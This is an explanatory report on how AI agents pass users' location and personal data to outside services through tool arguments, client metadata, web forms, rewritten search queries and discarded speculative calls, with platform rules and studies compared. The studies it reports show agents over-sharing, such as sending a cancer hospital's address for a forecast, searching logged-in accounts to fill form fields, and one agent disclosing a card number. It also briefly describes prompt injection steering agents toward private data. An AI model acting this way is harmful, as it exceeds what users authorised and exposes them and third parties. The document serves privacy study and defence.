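# How AI agents leak users' location and personal data to third-party tools

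## What an AI agent knows about its user

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans steps and carries them out through other software on a user's behalf. People ask agents to book tables, return shoes, answer mail and check the weather. The model has no forecasts, restaurant listings or street maps of its own, so the agent gets them from outside services. To get an answer, it has to send each service some information, such as a place, a date, a name or a search phrase. Some of this is personal data, and it often goes to a company the user has never dealt with.

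The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes agentic AI as a language model or similar model connected to databases, memory, operating systems and other tools. This description excludes chatbots without such connections. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop: the model reasons about the goal, chooses an action, observes the outcome and repeats until the task is done. A tool is any software the model can use to act, such as a search engine, a calendar or a program that sends mail. A third-party tool is one run by a company other than the user or the agent's provider. The context is everything the model can read while it works, including the conversation, saved memory, files and earlier tool results.

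### One request, from the user to an outside company

*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) starts with a user who asks what the weather will be like next Thursday near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The application that runs the agent adds the question to the context, which already contains a description of each available tool. Under the Model Context Protocol (2024), a common standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting agents to tools, each description has a name, a plain-language explanation and a schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts. A weather tool's schema might list a location and a date. The model selects the tool, turns "next Thursday" into a calendar date and writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives a value, or argument, for each input. The application sends the call to the weather company's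 server, sometimes adding further data. The server returns the forecast, which enters the context, and the model writes a reply.

In Li and Xu's example, the agent requests a forecast by sending a weather company the location "Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, 1275 York Avenue, New York, NY 10065". A city and a date would have been enough. The company receives the name of a cancer hospital along with a date, while the user sees only the reply.

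Suppose instead that the user writes "my doctor's office". To find out which office that is, the agent may search the calendar for Thursday, open an appointment, copy the clinic's address and send it to a map service for coordinates before it requests any weather. Each lookup adds details to the context that the user never typed, such as the doctor's name, the department and the hour. *Shadow Data in Tool Calls* (Shabista, Gupta and Raunak, 2026) uses almost the same question to argue against the belief that an agent running on the user's own machine keeps data private. Even if the agent runs on a small computer at home, it still sends the exact coordinates of the doctor's office to a third party. Li and Xu estimate that a single request may set off between 5 and 20 tool calls.

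### The data within an agent's reach

What an agent knows about its user includes the data already in the model's context when it starts work and the data in accounts and files that the agent could open if the task seemed to require it.

An AI agent knows whatever its user types, dictates or uploads. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that people tell chatbots personal stories and sensitive details to get better advice, so their chat histories accumulate habits, preferences and secrets. Saved memory carries such details into later conversations. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant's memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail. The first version of the feature, from 2024, mostly recorded what the user told it to remember. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer method,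 in which a background process reviews many conversations, writes a summary of the user and keeps it up to date. For example, it changes a planned trip to Singapore in July to a past one once the date has passed. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it, and the same fact may remain in a file or a connected mailbox.

Mail and calendars hold information that people would not think to tell a chatbot, such as invoices, test results and when they are away from home. With Google's Personal Intelligence, users can connect the Gemini assistant to Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube history and the saved data of Search, Maps and Shopping. Woodward (2026), a vice-president at Google, recounts a visit to a tyre shop in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*. Gemini took his number plate from a photograph, found the exact version of his van by searching his mail,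 and suggested tyres based on his family's road trips to Oklahoma. Woodward considers it an advantage that Google already holds this data, so it need not go elsewhere for the personalisation to start. That is fair, but it gives no protection once the agent calls a tool that another company runs.

Files usually carry no access rules of their own, as Lahjouji and Colaco note, so an agent can read in full any file it can open. A browser profile adds cookies, browsing history, passwords and the addresses saved for filling in forms. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025), a study of eight agents that operate a web browser, notes that some such agents work inside the user's main browser or profile, and that many also connect to the user's mail, calendar and social media.

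The user's device also supplies data that the user never types. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the IP address, time zone, device type, device identifiers, the general area from which the device connects and, if the user chooses to provide it, a GPS position. However, an identifier that the company logs may never enter the model's context.

The context also grows during a task. A language model retains nothing between steps by itself, so the application supplies the record of the task again at each step. A message the agent opened at its second step can therefore still be in the context when the model writes a tool call at its ninth. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that fill in web forms, describes this working context as the agent's main memory of what it has observed. Some agents also write results to long-term memory, which makes the history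 of one task available to the next.

Much of this information concerns other people. Users who connect their address book to ChatGPT upload the details of contacts who do not use OpenAI's services. Google advertises insights about "your relationships, and people in your world", and requires users to turn on face grouping if they want to connect their photographs. Cheong and colleagues treat the exposure of referees, travelling companions and relatives as a separate harm, because these people never visited the website that received their data and never agreed to its release. Some of an assistant's information about a family may also be wrong. Woodward warns that Gemini can miss a divorce, or conclude from hundreds of photographs at a golf course that a parent loves golf, when the parent was there for a son. An agent that includes such a mistake in a tool call sends the tool false information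 about someone.

### The forms that location takes

Nearly all of these sources contain location data, which is easy to recognise only when it appears as coordinates. Latitude and longitude are angles, which software usually writes as decimal degrees. The Earth's circumference through the poles is about 40,000 km, so one degree of latitude covers about 111 km (40,000 ÷ 360). Each further decimal place divides that distance by ten.

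| Decimal places in the latitude | Size of one step, north to south | What it roughly picks out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 km | a region |
| 1 | 11 km | a city |
| 2 | 1.1 km | a neighbourhood |
| 3 | 110 m | a block |
| 4 | 11 m | a building |
| 5 | 1.1 m | a doorway |

The length of a degree of longitude shrinks towards the poles in proportion to the cosine of the latitude. In New York, at about 41 degrees north, it is about 84 km, so a position given to two decimals identifies a rectangle of roughly 1.1 km by 0.84 km. In Manhattan more than twenty thousand people may live in a rectangle of that size, and the rounding hides a user well. In open country the rectangle may contain a single farm, and the same rounding hardly hides the user at all. A phone's satellite fix is usually accurate to a few metres, so a fifth decimal is more precise than the measurement itself.

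A street address locates a user about as precisely as coordinates with four or five decimal places. Both count as precise location, while a city or region counts as coarse location. Products base their location settings on this distinction. PPC Land's trade-press report *ChatGPT quietly rolled out location sharing* distinguishes the broad geographic signal that ChatGPT can use from the address-level GPS coordinates that a user can also choose to share, and notes that device sharing is off by default.

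An agent can still estimate a user's location when device location sharing is off. Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* explains that a company can approximate a general location by matching the connection's IP address to a geographic region. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may use this estimate alone to turn a question about good restaurants "near me" into a search for top restaurants in San Francisco, and the outside search provider receives the city but not the IP address. The estimate can be more precise than a city. In one test, Ukani and colleagues saw ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's browser-operating agent, work out a ZIP code from the IP address and submit it to a page that required one before showing a price.

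Named places are harder to classify. "Memorial Sloan Kettering" contains no street or number, but anyone can look up the address, and the name also suggests why someone might be there. The same is true of a mosque, a school or a law firm that handles bankruptcies. Photographs can also reveal a location, even without a caption. *Position* (2025), a paper on language models and privacy, describes models that infer precise locations from seemingly anonymous photos.

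An agent learns a user's routines only over time. In an example from OpenAI's account of memory, a user back from Singapore asks for take-out that is still open, without giving a location, and receives suggestions around Portola Valley, California. A calendar with the same clinic every second Thursday, or a year of map searches that start from one street, lets an agent infer the user's home, workplace and pattern of absences, although no single entry contains all three.

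### Three causes of leakage

A company can receive data it doesn't need when the model puts too much into a call, when the tool or web form requires too much, or when someone plants text that steers the agent. These causes can combine in a single task, but they need different remedies.

Li and Xu use the term over-sharing for tool calls that contain more sensitive data than the tool requires. Examples include the hospital address and a calendar entry that an agent titles "Chemotherapy Session – Dr. Patel, Oncology" when "Appointment" would have been enough. Li and Xu explain that models aim to complete the task, and extra detail might help with that and won't get in the way. Over-sharing happens mainly through free-text inputs such as search queries, descriptions and notes, because the schema does not limit what they may contain. *AgentCIScope* (2026), a test of agents across several kinds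 of environment, found that agents built on Claude models and GPT-6 generally protected passport numbers, card details and passwords better than booking details, personal preferences and messages. The better-protected items look sensitive in any context, while a hotel booking looks harmless even though it reveals where a person will sleep.

With an excessive request, by contrast, the agent supplies data because a form has a field for it. Cheong and colleagues distinguish two sets of sources: L, which the user has provided for the task, and H, more sensitive sources which the user has not provided but which the agent can reach. An information gap arises when a form has a field for data that is in H but not in L. In their example of a product return, the user gives the item, the date of purchase and the reason, but the shop's form has a field for something further. The full order history and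 payment details are one click away in the logged-in account. A person might leave the field blank, but the agent tends to search the account, which brings unrelated records into its context. If the page then presents some optional fields as useful, the agent may fill those in too.

To measure the gap's effect, Cheong and colleagues ran job applications, returns, travel bookings and medical intake forms through three agent frameworks and six models. Removing the gap cut unauthorised disclosure by more than half. In their tests, the website operator designs the form to extract data, but the form contains only visible, legitimate text. A shop that never removed unnecessary questions from its forms could create the same gap. When Ukani and colleagues hid a shoe price behind a request for personal details, most of the agents that disclosed nothing typed in a placeholder such as "test@example.com"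 or reported that they could not get the price. Browserbase's Director disclosed even the fictitious user's credit card number.

Security researchers study hostile text. An agent reads web pages, messages and tool results written by strangers, and an attacker can place instructions in them that the model follows as if they came from the user. This is usually called prompt injection, and private data within the agent's reach is a natural target. Over-sharing can happen without anyone setting out to deceive. The weather company may be what Lahjouji and Colaco call honest but curious, a provider that follows the protocol while trying to learn more than it should.

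### Four views on what should limit the flow

Much of the debate about tool calls that no attacker has interfered with is over who should decide what data leaves the agent, and when. Some would leave the decision to users, who choose which accounts to connect and how exact a location to share, and to platforms, which set rules for the companies whose tools they admit. Others would have the agent judge, for each call, whether a piece of information is appropriate for its recipient, an approach that draws on a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. Engineers who doubt that a model can judge this reliably would put separate software between the agent and the tool to remove data or make it less precise before it is sent. A fourth view is that data protection law already limits what companies may send, receive and keep, whichever technical design they choose.

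The user with the oncologist gives permission when they connect their calendar, perhaps months before they ask the question. The agent's judgement matters when the model writes the location, and a filter could still change the hospital's address to "New York" before the call is sent. The law binds the companies throughout, but a regulator will probably look only after the weather service has the data. Supporters of the four views also disagree on matters of fact: how much agents over-share, whether the extra data improves their work, and what a server can infer even from a call that contains only a city and a date. They disagree, too, on whether a user who once pressed "Allow" should be held responsible for what followed.

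## How a tool call carries location and personal data to an outside server

Agents can reach outside services in several ways, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has become the usual one. According to Bansal's *Building privacy-safe MCP servers*, the major AI platforms adopted it within a year of its release, and a Linux Foundation body took it over in December 2025. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the software kits developers use to build on MCP when it released the 28 July 2026 revision. The format is public, so anyone can check what data a call can carry. To find out what data a product actually sends, users depend on the company's own documents, which change every few months and do not always agree with one another.

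### From the schema to the result

Before an agent can use a tool, its application requests the list of tool descriptions from the server. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a weather tool has one required input, `location`, a text string described as "City name or zip code". The model reads this description like any other text. A hospital's full address is also a string, so it satisfies the schema just as "New York" does. A developer could cap the length or accept only names from a list, but the example does neither. The specification requires servers to validate their inputs, but this happens after they have received the data.

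The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can choose and call them without an instruction from the user. Consumer products work this way. Claude can bring a connected app into a conversation on its own, according to Anthropic's guide to connectors (its name for connected services) as of November 2026. Gemini automatically uses an app if one is available, according to Google's help page as of June 2026. Users may not realise a tool has been called.

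The call below is invented for the user in Li and Xu's example, who wanted a forecast near their oncologist. It follows the July 2026 format but omits a few technical fields, and it adds metadata that OpenAI's *Reference*, a page for developers of ChatGPT apps, listed in October 2026. The user is at home in Hoboken, New Jersey, on Saturday 5 December.

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
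    "name": "get_forecast",
    "arguments": {
      "location": "Memorial Sloan Kettering, 1275 York Avenue, New York",
      "date": "2026-12-10"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "example-assistant", "version": "3.1"
      },
      "openai/userLocation": {
        "city": "Hoboken", "region": "New Jersey", "country": "US",
        "timezone": "America/New_York",
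        "latitude": 40.74, "longitude": -74.03
      },
      "openai/subject": "user-7f3a",
      "openai/session": "conv-91c2"
    }
  }
}
```

| Field | Who fills it in | What the weather company can learn |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | the model | The user wants a forecast |
| `location` | the model | The user has some connection with a cancer hospital |
| `date` | the model | The visit is probably on Thursday 10 December |
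| `clientInfo` | the application | Which assistant the user has |
| `userLocation` | the application | The user is in or near Hoboken now |
| `subject` | the application | Whether the same person has sent earlier calls |
| `session` | the application | Which calls belong to one conversation |

The model wrote the arguments, and the application added all the client metadata under `_meta`. If the model had written "New York" instead of the hospital's address, the last four rows of the table would not have changed.

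A single argument can also give an outside server access to a whole document. If a ChatGPT app declares a file as an input, ChatGPT passes the app a download link and a file identifier, sometimes with the file's name and type.

A user might notice the hospital's address if the application displayed the call before sending it. Model Context Protocol (2025) states as a general principle that applications must obtain explicit consent before exposing user data to servers, but for individual calls it says only that applications "should" show the user a tool's inputs first, to avoid malicious or accidental leaks. Even an application that did so might show only the arguments, not the metadata.

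Model Context Protocol's design principles also say that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation, which stays with the agent's application. According to *Understanding MCP privacy and data handling*, by the software company CloudBees, the company sees which operations an agent requests from its server, the parameters and the user's account, but not the user's prompts. This separation depends on what the model puts in the parameters. If a tool has a free-text field for notes, the model can copy a paragraph of the conversation into it, and the application will send it like any other argument.

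Once the call arrives, the server's operator can log it, and some operators pass the record to another company. One such company, MCPcat, runs an analytics platform for MCP servers. Its *Privacy Policy* (2026), updated in June, lists the data it collects from the servers' users: IP addresses, session identifiers, calls with their parameters and responses, and an AI interpretation of the user's intent. The agent's provider may also keep a copy. Anthropic stated in April 2026 that its telemetry covers all the data passed into tool calls and the server's response.

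The result then enters the model's context, and the model can use it in the next call, as when an address from the user's calendar went to a map service. Results can also prompt the model to disclose more. Under the specification, applications should show the model a tool's error messages so that it can correct its input and try again. If a weather server rejected "New York" as too vague, the obvious correction would be a fuller address.

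A server can also reply that it needs more input before it can finish. In the specification's example, the weather tool requests the user's GitHub username, which a forecast doesn't need. The application then repeats the original call with the answer and a string of characters that the server supplied to keep track of the request. That string looks random but begins with an encoded copy of the location, "New York", so a search of the call for place names would find the unencoded copy and miss this one.

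### What ChatGPT attaches to a call

OpenAI documents its metadata in more detail than Anthropic or Google. Its developer reference describes the location field as a "coarse location hint" with a city, region, country, time zone, longitude and latitude. ChatGPT may also attach the user's language setting, a description of the browser or device, and anonymised identifiers for the user, the conversation and the user's organisation. OpenAI warns developers that the location may be missing and that they should never rely on it to control access.

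In sample code on the same page, a tool named `recommend_cafe` has an empty schema, so the model writes no arguments. The server reads the city from the location hint and returns nearby cafés. Software that inspected only the arguments would not detect that the user's location had gone to the café company.

The user identifier is for "rate limiting and identification", and the conversation identifier lets a server link calls within a session. To limit how often one person uses a service, the server needs an identifier that stays the same for some time. OpenAI does not specify there how long the user identifier lasts, or whether two companies receive the same one for the same person. If they do, they could combine their records. The July revision of MCP removed its own session identifier for reliability and scale, but ChatGPT's conversation identifier gives its apps another way to link calls.

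OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, a help page for users updated in late August 2026, says that an app may receive relevant parts of the conversation and, if memory is on, relevant memories. Depending on the app, it may also receive the user's IP address, device or browser information, and an approximate location, which can include approximate coordinates or a postal code that OpenAI derives from the IP address. Apps receive a more precise device location only if the user enables a feature that shares it.

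The help page mentions an IP address and a postal code, but the developer reference has no field for either. The help page also leaves out the user and conversation identifiers that the reference lists. The IP address may be exposed through the interface that many apps display inside ChatGPT, such as a map or a booking form. This interface runs in the user's browser and can contact web domains that the developer has declared. Any server that a browser contacts directly can see its IP address. OpenAI does not confirm that this is what the help page refers to.

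Neither page gives the precision of the "approximate" coordinates. They could mark the centre of the city, which would reveal no more than the city's name does, or the centre of a postal district, which may narrow the user down to a neighbourhood. The number of decimal places in a real call would not settle this, because software can give four decimals for the centre of a large city as well as for a front door. OpenAI would have to publish the size of the area the coordinates represent.

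It is also unclear where a user's precise location goes. When OpenAI launched device location sharing on 26 March 2026, PPC Land reported that the company deletes the precise position after using it for a response, while any nearby places named in the answer remain in the chat history. According to OpenAI's page on web search, updated around 20 October 2026, ChatGPT may also share the user's location with "trusted third-party providers" of business listings or weather reports. On that page, OpenAI promises to minimise what it shares for this purpose but does not specify whether the providers receive coordinates, a street or a district. When OpenAI deletes the precise position, any copy a provider has kept remains.

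### Search queries the user did not write

When an agent searches the web, the argument is a phrase that the model usually composes. According to the same page, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries for its search partners. In OpenAI's example, a biotech researcher wants the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after reviewing the results, send another provider the query "CHS-114 conference 2025". The researcher never mentioned CHS-114, and the model presumably picked up the name from the first results, so the second query reflects both the original topic and the direction the research took.

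Rewriting a user's message as a search query can protect the user, for example by reducing a long message about an illness to the name of a drug. It can also add facts the user left out, because ChatGPT may draw on saved memories. In OpenAI's example, someone who once mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, and ChatGPT may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". The added detail improves the results and probably does little harm. But if the saved memory were that the user has kidney disease, a search for restaurants could reveal it.

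OpenAI shares less data with search partners than with apps. It withholds both account information and the IP address from search partners, so they receive a query without the user's name, unless the query itself identifies someone. OpenAI does not state on the page whether a partner can tell that several queries came from the same conversation.

### Forms and clicks

An agent that operates a browser can send personal data to a company that has no MCP server and has never published a schema. The tool call goes to the browser, with an instruction such as "type this name in that field", and the website receives ordinary web traffic. The agent reads the form's labels to learn what data to enter, as it would read a schema. The website's scripts can read a field as soon as the agent fills it in, even if the agent never submits the form. Clicks also send data, because the address of the next page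 may contain a search term or a travel date, and the browser sends the site's cookies with the request.

Cheong and colleagues showed how far an agent may go to fill an empty field, and companies set different limits on this. When booking a restaurant, ChatGPT may ask permission to share the user's name and email address. The user can agree once or for all future bookings, or type in the details themselves. With permission, ChatGPT fills in only visible, empty fields.

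According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the accompanying answers, last updated on 26 October, Gemini will share "necessary info" with other services when it uses its remote browser to complete a task. This can include the user's name and address or information the user finds sensitive, and may come from connected apps and folders. Google advises users to supervise such tasks closely and warns that Gemini may share data with third parties unexpectedly.

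Google is more cautious about telephone calls that Gemini makes for a user, such as to a restaurant. Before dialling, Gemini shows the user the details it plans to share, and the user must approve them. Google also says that Gemini will not disclose card numbers, passwords or health information during the call. A restaurant needs only a few details, which Gemini can list in advance. A similar preview is harder to offer for browser tasks because they may lead to forms that neither the user nor Google has seen before, though an agent could still stop at each new form.

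### Calls whose results the agent discards

Waiting for each tool to respond before calling the next slows an agent down, so some systems predict which calls the agent will need and send them while the model is still planning. If the prediction is wrong, the agent discards the result. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "ghost tool call" for a discarded call that an outside party was able to observe. The company that received the call may already have logged it by the time the agent discards the result.

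In one example, a user wants to know the penalty for breaking a lease early. The agent searches for tenant law and bases its answer on the results, but it also searches for free apartments, looks up eviction law and queries a service that lists personal loan rates. The user sees a reply about the lease, while the outside companies have records suggesting that the user might be facing eviction and need money, which the user never said and which may be untrue.

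Mohammadi and colleagues define the extra exposure by comparing two sets of calls. Let *S* be all the calls that the agent sent and *C* the calls whose results it used, so that *C* is a subset of *S*. For an observer *i*, such as a search company, *O*ᵢ(*S*) is what it recorded, and *O*ᵢ(*C*) is what it would have recorded if the agent had sent only the calls in *C*. The extra exposure is then

Δᵢ = *O*ᵢ(*S*) \ *O*ᵢ(*C*),

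which means everything in the first record that is absent from the second. The loan company would have received nothing without the speculation, so its entire record of the user counts as extra exposure.

To measure the effect of speculation, the researchers wrote 30 tasks, each with a hidden sensitive topic, and fixed in advance which calls the agent would end up using. Claude Opus 4.7 then played the outside company and tried to pick the topic from a list, based on the calls it could see. It succeeded 44% of the time without speculation and 97% of the time with it. The size of the effect varied widely with the set-up. When a language model planned the same tasks freely, the observer identified 49% of the topics with speculation. On a larger set of 150 tasks, with a longer list of topics to choose from, the figure was about 10%, compared with less than 1% for a random guess.

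Deleting sensitive material from the record after the agent had chosen its plan made no difference, and the observer still identified 97% of the topics in the first test. Restricting speculation to tools that only read data did not help either, because a search engine has to receive a query before it can return anything. Replacing sensitive phrases with general ones before sending the calls reduced the figure to 53%.

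Speculation cut the median waiting time by only about 5% with a single search tool and by 12% when at least three calls ran in parallel. These results come from a prototype, so they show what speculation can expose, but not how often people's assistants speculate. In the documents discussed here, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose whether their products send speculative calls.

### How Anthropic's and Google's documents compare

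| Recipient and date of the documents | Location | Identifiers | IP address |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT apps, August and October 2026 | City, region, country, approximate coordinates or postal code; precise position if the user enables it | User, conversation and organisation | May be included |
| ChatGPT's search partners, October 2026 | General location | No account information | Withheld |
| Claude's remote connectors, April 2026 | None attached as metadata | None, unless the user signs in to the service | Withheld |
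| Gemini's connected apps, October 2026 | Included, precision not given | Not specified | Not specified |

In April 2026, Anthropic told developers that it does not forward users' IP addresses, user IDs or other metadata to MCP servers. Calls to remote connectors come from Anthropic's cloud, so the server receives an Anthropic IP address. A developer who wants to recognise individual users has to have them sign in, as many useful connectors, such as mail or calendars, already do.

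Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, instead connects to servers directly from the user's computer, so the connection can expose the user's IP address to an outside server even though Anthropic has not forwarded it.

Claude may still have the user's approximate location. Anthropic's *Does Claude use my location?*, as it stood in November 2025, says that features such as web search may use the IP address to estimate a city or region. Users can switch this off, but not a coarser estimate that Anthropic uses for security. Anthropic's developer documentation shows a search tool that accepts an "approximate" location with a city, region, country and time zone, and no coordinates in the example. A ban on forwarding metadata does not prevent the model from writing the user's city, or an address from their calendar, into a tool call's arguments.

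Google's privacy notice describes what Google stores more precisely than what it sends. By default, Gemini gets the user's general area from their IP address or from the home and work addresses in their Google account. With permission, it also uses the device's precise location. It may receive a precise location from another Google service, such as Maps, even if the user has turned off precise location in the Google app.

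Before saving a location with the user's Gemini activity, Google enlarges it to an area of more than 3 square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. By comparison, coordinates in New York rounded to two decimal places cover about 0.9 square kilometres. The 1,000-user minimum also makes the area larger in the countryside. OpenAI publishes no comparable figure for its approximate coordinates.

Google applies this minimum-area rule to its own records, but the notice lists "info about your location" among the data that Gemini shares with connected apps, without giving a minimum area. Outside companies handle the data under their own policies, and deleting Gemini activity does not delete what they have received. Users can also connect an MCP server of their choice, which Google does not control, monitor or secure.

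## The case for permission and platform rules

An agent cannot book a table without giving the restaurant a name, a time and the number of guests, or order a taxi without saying where to send the car. The companies that run agents therefore treat disclosure as part of the service, and rely on users' choices and their own store rules to limit it. *Designing Loyalty*, a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), accepts that an agent can do more for people when it has data from many parts of their lives, but adds that the same access creates a privacy risk they cannot see.

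Leaving the choice to users makes sense because no general rule can satisfy both someone who would happily give a weather company their address and someone who would not give it their city. A store, meanwhile, can inspect a tool once, before many people use it, and has more expertise than most of them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues call permissions "indispensable" for meaningful user control, but argue that conventional permissions do not suit agents, which act without stopping for approval. They propose software that learns what influences people's permission decisions and manages permissions automatically.

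### Switches, connections and prompts

ChatGPT's device location sharing has been optional since its launch in March 2026. According to Devicebase's *A simplified sidebar on mobile* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's release note, turning it on also turns on precise location. Mobile users can then turn off precise location and keep sharing an approximate one, according to an OpenAI passage quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Enables Location Sharing For More Localized Near Me Results*. The Keyword, a trade site, reports that parents can disable location sharing on teenagers' accounts. A user who wants to share only an approximate location therefore has to find a second setting, and many people never change a default. Location sharing controls only what the device supplies, not the addresses in a user's calendar or mail.

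When someone connects another account, such as a calendar, to Claude, that service issues a token, a digital key limited to the permissions, or scopes, that the user approved. Claude requests the scopes that the connector lists as required. If the connector lists none, Claude requests those published by the service's authorisation server, which Anthropic warns may be broader than the connector needs. Users can disconnect at any time, and Anthropic then deletes the token. *Claude* (2025), a guide from the campaign group Privacy International, recommends reviewing connectors regularly, disconnecting unused ones and also removing Claude in the other service's settings. For organisations, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise at Edu* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, announced in June 2026 that administrators could choose which actions ChatGPT may take in the messaging service Slack.

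These permissions cover one connection at a time. Suppose a user lets the agent read their calendar and separately lets it use a weather tool. Both decisions are reasonable, but neither settles whether the agent may send an address from the calendar to the weather company. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gap between access and authorisation. Conventional tool permissions determine whether an agent may call a tool, but not which facts it may include in the call.

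A confirmation prompt can close this gap if it shows the user the data before the agent sends it. ChatGPT's request to share a name and email address with a restaurant and Gemini's preview before a phone call both work this way. But companies mostly reserve prompts for actions with serious consequences. Anthropic's directory policy requires explicit confirmation before connectors in finance, law, medicine or insurance take irreversible or high-consequence actions. A request for a forecast is not irreversible and does not appear to be high-consequence.

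OpenAI requires developers to label each tool according to whether it only reads data, whether it can destroy anything and whether it reaches public or open-ended destinations. The application's safeguards draw on these labels. A weather lookup counts as read-only because it changes nothing, even though it sends a place and a date to a company. The application could ask the user for permission before every call, but a single request can set off so many calls that most people would probably soon approve them without reading the prompts.

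### OpenAI's rules for plugins

Platforms can spare users some of these decisions by restricting what tools may request. OpenAI lists outside tools in a directory of plugins for ChatGPT and Codex, its programming agent. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* apply to every plugin in the directory and cover personal data in detail.

| Data | What the guidelines require |
|---|---|
| Inputs in general | The minimum for the task, with no "just in case" fields |
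| The conversation | No full history, raw transcripts or accumulated context |
| The user's precise location | No requests for GPS coordinates or addresses |
| City or coordinates as an input | Developers should avoid such fields and get location from the application |
| Payment card data, protected health information, government identifiers, passwords and access keys | Prohibited |
| Other data that local law treats as sensitive | Only if strictly necessary, with legally adequate consent and prominent disclosure |
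| IP addresses, timestamps and query patterns | No tracking or profiling unless disclosed, narrowly scoped and subject to user control |

A tool may collect a brief statement of what the user wants, but only if this meaningfully improves the result and the tool collects no more data than the request needs. Developers may not get around the ban on transcripts by reconstructing the conversation from smaller pieces. They must also publish each operation as a separate tool with its own schema, so that they cannot hide operations OpenAI has not reviewed inside a general-purpose tool.

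Every plugin must have a published privacy policy that lists the categories of personal data collected, why the data is collected, the categories of recipients, how long the developer keeps the data and any controls the user has. Users can read the policy before they install the plugin. Developers must verify their identity, and OpenAI may remove an approved plugin that it later finds in violation.

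If developers follow these rules, many tools will have no field for a home address or a paragraph of conversation. The model then has fewer opportunities to over-share, and users do not have to notice the problem themselves. The best argument for platform rules is that correcting a tool's schema once protects everyone who uses it.

### Why location goes through a separate channel

The rule on city and coordinate fields is the least obvious, because most weather tools seem to need a location input and the example in the Model Context Protocol's specification has one. OpenAI wants developers to get location through what it calls the client's "controlled side channel" instead, such as the metadata ChatGPT attaches to a call.

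Free text is hard to supervise. A user's position might appear in a search phrase as coordinates, a street, "near Memorial Sloan Kettering" or "two blocks from my sister's". An auditor would have to interpret every argument of every call to find out which companies had received it, and would miss some mentions. The side channel has a fixed field for location, so an auditor can list every server that received it and check how precise it was.

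The application, not the model, fills in that field. OpenAI can therefore apply the same rounding to every call, require consent before filling it in, and leave it empty once the user withdraws permission. Telling the model to stop mentioning the user's location would be much less reliable. However, withdrawing permission affects only future calls, and the arrangement helps the platform's auditors more than it helps users, who may never see the metadata.

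A side channel supplies the user's own location, which is sometimes the wrong one. The user in Hoboken, for example, wanted a forecast for a hospital in New York. A café finder can work from the user's position, but a weather, travel or property tool often needs a place that the user has only mentioned. The guidelines may allow for this, since they prohibit requests for the user's precise location but only tell developers to "avoid" general location fields. A developer who removed the field altogether might have to accept a general search phrase instead, and the location would then appear in that free text.

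### What tools actually ask for

The largest test of how developers behave under a platform's rules comes from an earlier OpenAI store, for GPTs. These are customised versions of ChatGPT that anyone can build without writing code. Creators can connect GPTs to outside services through "Actions", each with a schema and a link to a privacy policy. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, 2026) compared the data these schemas requested with the data the policies disclosed.

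The researchers combined listings they scraped in April 2024 with an existing dataset, for a total of 343,122 GPTs. Of these, 8,192 had at least one Action, and the researchers could reliably extract the inputs of 5,286, which had 44,102 inputs in total. They labelled 775 inputs by hand, using 83 categories, and trained a language model to classify the rest. Another program extracted from each privacy policy the types of data that the creator said they collected.

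About 35% of the inputs, or 15,392, fell into a category of personal or sensitive data. These included 2,568 web addresses and 2,493 language settings, which often reveal little. Without those two categories, the share falls to about 23%.

The largest group of inputs, 5,083, could capture a whole message or conversation, while only 774 asked for a geographic location, postcode or address. Because any of the 5,083 could also carry an address, a rule against location fields would have covered only a small part of the location data at risk. OpenAI's current ban on requesting transcripts would cover more of it.

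The privacy policies were worse than the schemas. Carrillo and colleagues rated disclosure as complete for 792 GPTs (15%), partial for 2,258 (43%) and broken for 2,004 (38%), where "broken" meant that the policy was missing, inaccessible or mentioned none of the relevant data. They left out the other 232, whose policies were not in English. The 15% overstates how many GPTs disclosed their data collection, because 753 of the 792 requested no personal data and so had nothing to disclose. Only the other 39 requested personal data and disclosed all of it. Some creators had used an automatic policy generator, and 142 links led to the Canadian government's website.

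The researchers also set up three small services to observe what ChatGPT sent. The weather service received the location exactly as the user had typed it, and no location if the user had not given one. The second service requested the user's original text with names and other sensitive details removed, but ChatGPT sent the full text. The third, a CV builder, had fields for contact details, salary, past jobs and more, and ChatGPT tried to fill every field with information from the prompt.

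The CV builder's schema had an effect similar to that of the web forms in Cheong and colleagues' tests. Shayesteh and Wilson discuss over-sharing that schemas invite in *From Conventional Web Privacy to Agentic Disclosure: How Tool Schemas May Invite LLM Oversharing*, which was on the July 2026 programme of the Seventh Workshop on Privacy in Natural Language Processing (PrivateNLP). Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite it in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* among studies that expose over-sharing. If broad schemas are a cause, platforms are well placed to act because they can reject a field before any user's data reaches it.

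### When a written rule meets pressure

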